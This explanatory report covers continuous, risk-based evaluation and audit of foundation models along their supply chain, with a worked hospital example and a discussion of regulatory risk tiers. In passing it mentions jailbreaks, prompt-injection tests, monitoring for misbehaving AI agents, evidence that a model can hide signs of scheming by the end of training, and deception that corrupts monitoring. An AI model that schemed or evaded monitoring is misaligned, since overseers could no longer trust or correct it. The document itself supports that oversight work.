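# Continuous, risk-based evaluation and audit of foundation models along their supply chain: design and feasibility

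## Why an evaluation result expires

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on a broad body of data and that many other products build on. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are well-known families. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The company usually pretrains the model on an enormous collection of text, then trains it further on much smaller, more carefully chosen data to turn it into a usable assistant. Models at or near the state of the art are called frontier models.

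Foundation models also brought a new division of labour. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) points out that one organisation typically trains and releases such a model, and others then adapt it to many purposes. A bank's chatbot and a hospital's letter-writing software may run on the same weights, so a fault in the model can affect both.

Companies and governments test foundation models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, mostly in the weeks before release. The models keep changing afterwards, and so do the people and products that use them. Continuous, risk-based evaluation and audit means scrutinizing a model for as long as it is in use, with the most effort where the possible harm is greatest.

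### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people attack the model to find its weak points. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) describes a narrow sense of the word, which covers only tests of the model and its outputs, and a broad sense, which also includes the effects of a working product on the people around it.

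An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, such as a law, an industry standard or the company's own safety policy. Suppose a developer reports an evaluation in which its model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests. An auditor would want to know who chose the requests, whether the tested model is the one being sold, and whether anyone left out a worse run. Answering these questions may require new tests, internal records or interviews with staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, and the audits it describes combine verification with evaluation.

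A snapshot audit describes one version of a model on one date. A continuous audit keeps its findings current through monitoring, periodic review and triggers, which are events or dates that make a new evaluation due. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want every finding to be reported with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions fail. Their design combines periodic reviews, reviews after major events and automated monitoring, so a continuous audit doesn't require every test to run all the time.

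### A model in a hospital

In a hypothetical supply chain, a developer trains a language model and tests it in March. The developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and test results, and reports in it that the model refuses to help people make toxins and seldom invents medical facts. A cloud company (the host) runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an API, an interface that other programs use to send requests. A software firm (the modifier) fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small specialised dataset, here several thousand old discharge letters. A hospital (the deployer) buys the firm's product and in September starts using it on the wards to draft letters for patients going home.

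When a hospital's safety committee asks for evidence about a model, a firm might hand over a system card from March. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) warns that the term "the model" can easily hide a gap between what a developer tested and what a deployer uses, because people take the shared name as proof that they are the same thing. It argues that one finding can support the next only if the two match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence accounts for any difference.

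The hospital's case fails on all five. The developer tested the weights before they were trained on discharge letters. Its questions came from test writers rather than from doctors at the end of a shift, and it tested the model without access to patient records. It counted invented facts, whereas the hospital cares about errors that get past the doctor who signs the letter. The tests were also six months old. The March findings may well be sound, but they don't show how the model performs on the hospital's letters, so the hospital needs its own evidence.

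### One version, one configuration, one date

An evaluation result describes one version of a model, in one configuration, at one date. A version is a particular set of weights, but several versions can share a product name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card dated 6 August, covers new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, that went into the ChatGPT chatbot that day. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, stayed on earlier versions with the same names, so the company labels the versions "July" and "August". A buyer who knows only that a product runs on GPT-5.6 Sol does not know which results apply.

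The configuration is everything around the weights that affects the model's answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, which is on general sale, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted customers. A test of dangerous abilities could give very different results on the two, so Anthropic specifies which one it tested. OpenAI varies the configuration with the purpose of the test. It measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting, where most use happens, and ability at the highest, to find the upper limit. It also runs its tests for disallowed content without the additional safeguards that protect the finished service. This is a reasonable way to examine the model's own behaviour, but the scores describe a slightly different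 system from the one ChatGPT users get.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives an example of a complete claim for an imaginary customer-support service. The buyer accepts a given version for a given population of customers only if testing shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure. The decision holds for a stated period, as long as changes stay within stated limits. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in companies, similarly ties an agent's qualification to a particular build and setting rather than treating it as permanent.

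Zhao separates changes in the service, in its use and in the measurement, because each can undermine a different part of the evidence. If the hospital extends the product from surgery to paediatrics, the old results on surgical letters remain valid, but they no longer describe the typical letter. If the software firm retrains the model, even the surgical results are in doubt. A change is material if it is large enough to cast doubt on an earlier finding, and much of the difficulty in designing continuous audits is specifying in advance which changes are material.

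### What can change in the system

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into changes to the model, to the software around it, and to the interface people use to access it, such as a chatbot or an API.

A model's **weights** change when the developer trains it further and issues a new version. Many APIs offer an alias, a general name that always points to a recent version, so a program that calls the alias switches models without any change to the software firm's code. Some updates come with new documentation. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists addenda to earlier system cards, including one for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026.

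Fine-tuning alters the same weights that produce a model's refusals, so a software firm that trains a model to write better letters can also change behaviour unrelated to letters. The Ada Lovelace Institute cautions that fine-tuning by a downstream user can change a model's behaviour unpredictably and may override built-in safety features.

A **system prompt** is a standing set of instructions that the product attaches to every request, usually out of the user's sight. The software firm's prompt might tell the model never to state a dose that is missing from the patient's record. If the firm deletes that instruction, any later letter could include such a dose, even though the model's weights are the same. Anthropic says that the safety instructions in its own chatbot's system prompt improve how it handles harmful requests, so a customer who uses the same weights through the API with a different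 prompt cannot assume the same behaviour.

**Filters** are separate programs, often called classifiers, that inspect requests and answers and block some of them. Loosening a filter lets more harmful content through, while tightening it may stop a hospital toxicologist from asking an ordinary question. Hosts can also add their own filters. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

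**Tools and documents.** A product can let the model search files, run code or send messages. If the hospital connects the letter-writer to its prescribing system, a wrong dose that would once have stayed in a draft can become an order to the pharmacy. Many products also use retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the request. A new edition of the hospital's treatment guidelines can then change the answers even if the model hasn't changed.

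Recent models can work through a problem at length before replying, and the amount of computing time they use is adjustable. More time often brings out abilities that a quick answer does not show, so a test at a low setting can understate what the same weights can do. Lowering the default setting to save money can also quietly lower quality. ChatGPT's August update gave paying users a slider for this setting, so they can change the configuration between one question and the next.

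**Serving software.** The host decides how the model runs. It may quantize the weights, rounding each number to fewer digits to save memory, and it may change how the program picks each word from the options the model ranks. It may also send some requests to a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site deeplearning.ai, reports that some prompts from testers of Claude Fable 5 went to a less capable model.

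### What changes around the system

A result can also go out of date while the weights and all the software stay exactly as they were.

The clearest reason a result expires is that people change how they use the product. In its first month the product serves one surgical ward, whose doctors read every draft closely. A year later it serves the whole hospital, some staff use it to answer patients' questions, and the drafts have been good for so long that people skim them. A test in March could not have sampled these later requests, because nobody had yet thought of making them. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) observe in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that users adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs and that unintended uses can appear after deployment.

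Methods of misuse change too. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a referral letter from outside the hospital. The developer's finding about toxins showed only that the model withstood the attacks its testers knew or could devise in March. A new jailbreak published in October can make that finding false for every copy of the model at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate all future failures, and *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) attributes the problem to testing in episodes while users, environments and attackers' tactics keep changing.

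A result can also expire because of the test itself. An evaluator may find a better way to prompt an old model and show that it had a dangerous ability all along, which means the first result was too low when it was published. Tests also become saturated, when most models score near the maximum, or contaminated, when their questions leak into training data and a high score may reflect memory. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for documenting tests in which designers state in advance which events should make them reconsider a test, such as saturation or contamination. However, changing a test breaks the comparison with earlier scores. OpenAI cautions readers against comparing its latest figures directly with those in older system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed.

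### Who makes the change and who would notice

The roles below are typical, and one company may fill several of them. OpenAI, for example, trains a model, hosts it and sells the chatbot.

| What changes | Who usually makes the change | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer; others if it announces the new version or if they retest |
| Further training | Modifier | Modifier; the developer may never learn of it |
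| System prompt | Developer for its own chatbot, modifier for its product | The author of the prompt; users may sense a change in tone or refusals |
| Filters | Developer, host or modifier | The filter's operator; users whose requests suddenly fail |
| Tools and documents | Modifier or deployer | Modifier and deployer |
| Computing time per answer | Developer, host, modifier or user | Whoever controls the setting or pays for the computing |
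| Serving software | Host | Host; customers who repeat the same test regularly |
| Users and uses | Deployer and its staff | Deployer, if it keeps and reads records of use |
| Methods of misuse | Attackers and security researchers | Developer's and host's abuse teams; outside researchers |
| Tests | Evaluators and researchers | Evaluators and developer; the deployer only if someone tells it |

The party that makes a change nearly always knows about it, but whether anyone further along the chain finds out depends largely on disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users experience without corresponding public disclosure. Both a new filter and a new set of weights can qualify. Outsiders can detect some of these changes by sending the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers. Researchers have used this method to record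 cases of drift, a change in a model's behaviour over time, but the method seldom reveals what was changed.

Users often encounter failures that controlled testing missed, but they lack the access needed to find the cause. In the scheme that Vadlamani and colleagues set out, a company's internal teams can examine the model and its training records, trusted third-party auditors can examine part of this under controlled conditions, and outside researchers and users see only the model's inputs and outputs. If a discharge letter gives the wrong dose in November, the doctor who catches it cannot tell whether the cause was a new version, the host rounding the model's weights, an edited system prompt or an outdated guideline in the hospital's files. The developer could rule out a new version in minutes, but it has never seen the letter, and patient confidentiality may prevent the hospital from sending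 it.

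## Proposed designs for continuous evaluation and audit

Since 2023, researchers have published several designs for keeping findings about a model up to date. The designs specify who checks what, how often, and when an old finding is no longer valid. Most have not been put into practice, so support for them still comes more from argument than from results.

### Audits at three layers

Mökander and colleagues proposed an early design with three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the developer as an organisation, including how it gathers training data, how it assigns responsibilities, and whether it plans to monitor the model after release. A model audit tests the model before release, covering at least its performance, its robustness to unexpected input, its truthfulness, and how easily someone could extract private training data from it. An application audit checks that a finished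 product, such as the hospital's letter-writer, is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended, then studies its effects on people.

Each audit provides information for the others. The software firm learns about the model's known weaknesses from the model audit, and the application auditor checks that the firm took them into account. Records of errors on the wards go back to the developer, which should use them to improve the model and correct its documentation. A governance auditor checks that the developer has a way to receive these records.

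The last of the blueprint's seven claims is that audits need some continuous checks after release. Mökander and colleagues argue for these checks on the grounds that large models show abilities nobody predicted and that some models learn as they receive new data. The second reason is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a model with fixed weights doesn't learn from use. A better reason is that developers keep replacing the weights, but the blueprint doesn't fully address this. Its continuous checks are part of application audits, while model audits take place before release. If a developer issues new weights, a hospital using the model may notice more errors, but the blueprint doesn't settle whether the update counts as a release that needs its own model audit. The blueprint would also make governance and model audits compulsory for every developer but use application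 audits selectively, so many products would go without the continuous checks.

### Matching the check to the pace of change

Brundage and colleagues extend continuous scrutiny to the developer and time each check by how fast its subject changes and how much harm is possible. Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year. Auditors would also review each training run, release or incident to check whether the company applied its controls and made a sound decision about the risk. Software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour through the API, the settings around it and patterns of use, and raise an alert when the system departs from what the auditor certified. A safeguard that changes slowly may still need frequent checks if it protects against a grave danger.

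A certificate in this scheme lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It also states what would count as a material change. After such a change, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed it. A simpler alternative is to give every certificate an expiry date. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes, and auditors would try not to overreact to trivial ones. An oversight body could run a public website showing each company's latest audit conclusions.

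If a certificate for the March finding on toxins named only the version and its filters as conditions, it would stay in force even after a new jailbreak made the finding false. It would need a further condition, such as that no reliable attack has become public since the test, and someone would have to watch for one.

### Assurance levels and access

An auditor who sees little of a company can offer little assurance about it, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and want every audit report to state which level the audit reached.

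| Level | Usual length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
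| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

Switching off the classifiers shows what the model could do if they failed. Otherwise, an AAL-1 auditor relies largely on what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations and looks for signs that the company reported only the favourable ones. The auditor also builds a statistical signature of the tested model to confirm that customers get the same model. AAL-4 is meant to detect cheating by a determined and well-funded company, and could support an international treaty.

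Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. This is a problem for the lapsing certificate, because in their scheme certificates that downgrade automatically after a material change appear only at AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor does limited monitoring, but an AAL-1 auditor leaves after a few weeks or months, so an AAL-1 certificate can lapse only on a fixed date or when somebody reports a change.

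The design also covers only developers of frontier models whose weights are not public. It leaves out companies that build on such models without greatly extending their abilities, which would include both the software firm and the hospital.

### Auditors inside the company

Many large companies already have an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish how often the team revises its plan of what to audit from how often it audits each item.

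An audit plan can be fixed for a year, revised at set times during the year, or rolling, with the team reordering its priorities whenever the risks change. Gomez and colleagues show how quickly a fixed plan could go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. A team with a rolling plan could have brought forward its review of cyber safeguards at once. Revising a plan mainly takes the chief auditor's time, whereas an extra audit occupies the whole team and the engineers it interviews. Gomez and colleagues regard an annual plan with periodic updates as the minimum for a frontier developer and a rolling plan as the more ambitious choice.

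One proposed design combines annual audits, continuous automated checks and rapid reviews. Findings about governance stay valid longest, so annual audits suit them. Findings about logging and access controls go out of date sooner, and software can check access controls continuously. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest because new jailbreaks keep appearing. An unexpected problem would call for a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. Auditing everything every quarter would exhaust the safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. Automated checks reduce that burden, but someone then has to audit the software that performs them.

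Internal auditors know their company well, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of its risk or alignment staff. The evaluators would concentrate on the company's own use of AI, including whether its monitoring detects misbehaving AI agents and whether its security controls can contain them. They would work continuously, investigate serious incidents and material changes as they arise, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but the evaluators would say whether the removed information affected their conclusions.

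Charnock and colleagues favour continuous evaluation because companies keep altering their internal monitoring, so findings from a periodic visit may be out of date. The first two pilots, in 2026, lasted only three weeks and six days, and each covered a narrow range of activity. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement.

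### Which evidence a change undoes

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes invalidating only the evidence that an update affects, so that auditors need not repeat every test after each update. Each test result goes into a register with its date, an owner, the exact configuration tested and a review date. The entry also lists the components on which the result depends, such as the model, the prompt or a tool, and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, its rating and the size of the change determine what happens to the evidence.

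| Size of the change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | Evidence stands | Evidence stands |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | Evidence stands |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" sets a deadline for repeating the test. Until then, the old result can support the product's existing use but not an expansion of it. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again, and an unresolved claim about a severe or irreversible harm blocks full deployment. An entry that lists no dependencies moves to "retest" after any change larger than a patch, so a company can't avoid the rules by leaving the list blank.

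Srivastava describes the table as a set of illustrative defaults and has tried the method only on an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. Nobody has yet shown that the method leads to better decisions, but it turns the vague idea of a lapsing certificate into a procedure that a hospital could follow and an auditor could check.

### One year at the hospital

None of these designs covers the whole supply chain in detail, so this example combines several. The developer has a certificate from an outside auditor, as Brundage and colleagues propose. The hospital has a certificate for the letter-writer, supported by a register of three tests. The dose test compares the doses in draft letters with patients' records. The injection test hides instructions in referral letters to see whether the model obeys them. The records test checks that the hospital's own software shows the model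 only the right patient's file. The dose and injection tests depend critically on the model, and the records test only peripherally.

In October, the developer makes a minor update by training the model a little further, and tells its auditor and customers. Monitoring software compares the new version's behaviour with the behaviour the auditor certified and finds nothing out of range, so the developer's certificate remains valid. The software firm must repeat the dose and injection tests by a set deadline, but does not need to repeat the records test. The hospital's certificate remains valid in the meantime, but the hospital cannot extend the product to the children's wards until the new results are in.

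In January, the hospital wants the letter-writer to send orders straight to the pharmacy. The developer's certificate is unaffected, because its audit never covered the hospital's tools. For the hospital this is a major change, since a hidden instruction could now produce a prescription rather than just a strange sentence. The injection test depended critically on the old set of tools, so its result no longer applies. The software firm sends forged orders through a test copy of the prescribing system to see whether the system blocks every order without a doctor's signature. Because patients could be seriously harmed, Srivastava's rules require some evidence from outside the firm and bar anyone who evaluated the tool or owns the product from approving it. The old certificate still covers draft letters with the pharmacy link switched off, but sending orders requires a new certificate.

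In April, a patient receives ten times the intended dose. The hospital stops using the product and suspends its certificate, Srivastava's default response to actual harm of this severity. The software firm then tries to reproduce the error. If the cause was an outdated guideline in the hospital's files, the hospital corrects it and the developer keeps its certificate. If the model makes the same mistake with the correct guideline, the developer's auditor opens a review and flags the developer's certificate too, and other hospitals that use the model need a warning. Someone outside the team that fixed the fault checks the repair, and the hospital adds the case to its dose test before it restores the certificate.

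In July, the developer introduces a new model and announces that it will retire the old one in September. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, advises organisations to treat such a notice as the start of a new audit rather than as an IT matter. The developer's auditor reviews the new model's tests and the decision to release it, carries over last winter's findings about the developer's governance, and issues a new certificate. The software firm fine-tunes the new model on its discharge letters and restarts the dose and injection tests, while a staff member confirms that the records test still applies. The hospital's old certificate lapses on the day the hospital switches models.

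The combined scheme saves much work because the records test never has to be repeated and the governance review happens only once. It also depends heavily on how the developer labels each change. If the developer had called October's update a patch, a staff member could have approved the old dose results without new tests, whereas calling it major would have invalidated them immediately.

### Four rival views

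Some people would rather test a model thoroughly before release and then freeze it. Findings stay true for longer if the model doesn't change, and one long evaluation can be more thorough than a series of hurried ones. Buyers would know exactly what they were getting, and nobody would have to argue about which updates matter.

Freezing the weights removes one large source of uncertainty, and *Auditing a Moving Target* recommends that organisations use a fixed version where they can and record which model answered each request. But the software firm can still edit its prompt, the hospital can still add tools, and attackers can still find new jailbreaks. Freezing the filters as well would leave known jailbreaks unblocked. The hospital also can't make the developer keep an old version running forever. Even an excellent test at release can come too late to catch some problems. Charnock and colleagues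 cite evidence that a model can show signs of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goal, during training and hide them by the time it is finished. A fixed version is therefore useful within a continuous design because it reduces the number of retests, but it can't replace continuous evaluation.

Another view is that **auditors should assess the company rather than the model**. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so an audit of one model might finish only when its successor is released. Findings about governance stay valid longer and cost less to obtain, and a company with good governance should catch problems in all its models, including those unknown to outsiders.

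Brundage and colleagues accept much of this argument and treat the company as the most important unit of analysis. They warn that an auditor can assess a company's flagship model correctly but miss a riskier one used internally or built for a particular customer. Likewise, an auditor can learn little from a secure public API about whether thieves could copy the weights from the company's servers. However, a company can have good policies and still act badly. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that kept a risk register and had incident-handling policies, yet failed to fix a known weakness that attackers exploited in 2017. Auditors who read only the policies would have missed this failure. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to examine the company's models and computing hardware along with its governance.

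A third group would **regulate AI at the point of use**. A wrong word is more dangerous in a prescription than in a poem, and a hospital knows its patients far better than the AI developer does. Medicine also already has regulators with long experience of judging products. Mökander and colleagues concede that some harms, such as unfair discrimination, are hard to define without reference to a particular setting and local law.

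They nevertheless reject having to choose between auditing models and auditing products, because companies can set up checks at several stages of a supply chain. The hospital needs its own evidence, but it cannot inspect the training data or repair a fault in the weights, and hundreds of products may share that fault, so the developer should be audited too. A person who asks a general chatbot how to make a toxin isn't using a medical or financial product, so no specialist regulator would be responsible.

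The most serious objection is that **today's evaluations are too weak to support any certificate**. Mökander and colleagues admit that it is hard to know whether a test of truthfulness measures truthfulness. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much safety research still relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it, which gives an auditor nothing definite to measure. They cite the dispute over COMPAS, software used in American criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often it wrongly labelled people as high-risk, and the developer replied that the scores met a different definition of fairness. Both used the same data, so continuous monitoring would have prolonged the dispute without settling it.

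A weak certificate could also do harm. A hospital might relax its own checks because a model is certified, and a company might cite the certificate in its defense after an accident. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

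Brundage and colleagues would respond with certificates that claim less. For AAL-1, their sample conclusion is only that a three-week evaluation through an API found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Srivastava's rules are similarly strict about inconclusive results. In the refund example, all 25 attempts to force an excessive refund fail, but the safety claim remains unresolved because 25 attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate above the 10% limit. Such caution helps an expert who reads the whole report, but a busy buyer may see only the word "certified".

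Much of this objection concerns certificates rather than audits. Mökander and colleagues point out that certification needs predefined standards, whereas auditors can also look for risks that no standard mentions. An auditor can therefore report failures, repeat the company's tests and track its repairs without declaring the model safe. For the broadest safety claims, it currently seems better to withhold the certificate and continue the audits. Auditors can already check narrower claims, such as that a company followed its own release procedure or that a prescribing system blocks unsigned orders, and certificates confirming those claims would be useful.

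### What counts as a material change

All these designs rely on recognising a material change, but none defines it precisely enough to settle hard cases. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which errors matter, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed equivalent, even for how large an increase in capability should require a new certificate.

In practice, the developer usually decides whether an update is minor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds this weakness in both European and American rules. The developer knows the most about its updates, but it saves time and money by calling them minor. An outside auditor has less reason to understate a change but may not learn of it at all.

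Triggers can also fail because a company makes an honest mistake. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a score of only 10% for evaluation frequency to a policy under which a company reassesses later versions if they show meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Such a jump may already be too large for the safeguards by the time anyone notices it. The paper favors frequent tests at fixed intervals. Scheduled tests cost more when little is changing, but they still work when the company has misjudged a change, so a sensible design would use both triggers and a schedule.

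Small changes can also add up. Srivastava's table compares each change with its own threshold, so a developer could release twelve patches in a year without having to repeat a test. The December model might then behave very differently from the one the auditor saw in January. Srivastava leaves this problem unsolved but suggests that organisations set a limit on cumulative change. They could also compare every new version with the last one an auditor tested instead of with its immediate predecessor. That would catch gradual change, but only in behaviour that the comparison measures.

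A strict rule avoids these judgements. In Srivastava's refund example, permission to operate expires after 30 days, or immediately if the company changes the version of the model or its tools. This is easy to enforce for one small product, but a developer that updates a popular model every few weeks would put thousands of customers' certificates in doubt each time. Those customers might soon learn to ignore the warnings, and the developer might delay an urgent security fix to avoid a new audit. Under a lenient rule, however, certificates would remain valid after changes that had made them false.

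The proposed designs also include little about what must happen once a certificate has lapsed. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) stresses that audits produce information for others to act on and do not guarantee accountability. The hospital could refuse to use an uncertified model, but by then its doctors may depend on the product and have no replacement ready. Unless a law or contract forbids it, the developer can keep selling the model while the auditor decides whether the change was material.

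## How models and companies are assigned to risk tiers

Close scrutiny takes months of expert work, so laws and codes reserve it for some models and companies. They sort models, companies or uses into risk tiers, each with a set level of scrutiny. A tier can depend on how much computation went into training a model, what the model can do, how large the company is, what people use the product for, or how heavily someone has modified the model.

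These tests can give different results for a single product. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a software firm fine-tunes it with a further 10^22. A hospital then uses the fine-tuned model to triage emergency patients.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, its term for a foundation model, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model then enters the Act's top tier, which covers models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that can spread through the supply chain. Developers in this tier can show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and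 colleagues, 2025), or the EU Code for short.

California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher. They define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain two formulas for estimating the total compute, C. For many language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 16.7 trillion tokens would require about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The other formula is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is their peak speed, and U is the average share of that speed they achieve. Ten thousand chips,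 each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of it, would reach the same total in about 116 days.

A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities but considers it the most suitable basis at present.

A distilled model, which is a small model trained to imitate a larger one, could inherit much of a frontier model's ability and stay well below 10^25 FLOP, because the operations used to train the larger model do not count toward the small model's total. If the larger model generates private training data for the smaller one, the operations used to generate it do count, including those for text the developer discards. Compute estimates also need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in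 good faith may really have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

Training compute also becomes a less reliable measure of ability over time. As training methods improve, a new model can match an older one with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, developers keep spending more on training, so unremarkable models exceed a threshold meant for exceptional ones. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 developers, and they acknowledged that the compute threshold would go out of date. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so that standard changes as the field advances, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

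The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on criteria for systemic risk. The review could therefore update the threshold without producing a better measure of systemic risk.

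Compute is still useful as a first filter because it is easy to calculate and a developer can't lower it by testing the model poorly. But it doesn't show whether a model would refuse to help someone make a toxin or explain every step.

### Measured capability

The EU Code requires developers in the systemic-risk tier to find out what their models can do. For each systemic risk, the developer normally defines its own capability tiers and describes the safeguards each would require. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer still has a tier to monitor. The developer also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far, for example as a range of dates.

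Before deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the developer adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for later gains in ability, for safeguards that fail or that attackers get around, and for under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out an ability the model has. The EU Code contains no formula for the margin. In an invented example, a tier starts at a score of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the model scores 48%. Earlier tests of this kind understated models' abilities by up to 8 points, and the developer expects better tools to add 6 more before the next test. The model could then reach 62%, so the developer should treat the tier as reached even though the measured score is below 60%.

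Companies had written capability tiers before the Code existed, mostly in words rather than scores. In 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put a model in its "High" tier if the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a similar threshold that year at significant help to people with basic technical training. The companies differed more at the next level. OpenAI's "Critical" tier included helping experts develop dangerous new threats, while Anthropic's next threshold was substantial help to state weapons programmes.

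"Meaningful" and "significant" are vague enough that two honest companies could put the same model in different tiers. Anthropic faced this uncertainty in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule that out, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

A harder problem is that the tier depends on how hard the testers try. If one team spends two days on a model with simple prompts and another spends two months giving it tools and practice, they may report very different abilities. The developer usually pays for the tests and also for the safeguards that a high score would require, so it has little reason to fund the second team. A safety margin helps only if someone can roughly estimate how much the tests understate the model's abilities. The Code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a factor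 to consider. A developer could therefore compare its first score for each old model with the best score anyone later obtained, and use the gap to set the next margin.

Capability tiers also apply only to developers already covered by the rules under some other test. A company with a dangerous model below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to run the Code's tests unless the Commission intervenes. Similarly, the Illinois law requires only large companies with a model above 10^26 operations to publish the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

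### Company size

In the three American states, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies have the heaviest duties, including an annual independent audit in Illinois. Levi and colleagues note that New York's law also sets a threshold of more than $100 million in compute costs.

The argument for a revenue test is that an audit costs much the same whatever the developer's revenue, so it could put a small company out of business while barely affecting a large one. Companies also already have to calculate their revenue, and accountants know how to check it.

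However, revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up with billions in investment and few customers could train a frontier model and stay below the revenue threshold. A developer can also stay in the lower tier during its fastest growth. If its revenue rises from $100 million in 2028 to $2 billion in 2029, it doesn't become a large developer until 2030. New York's cost test also weakens over time, because the same number of operations costs less as chips improve.

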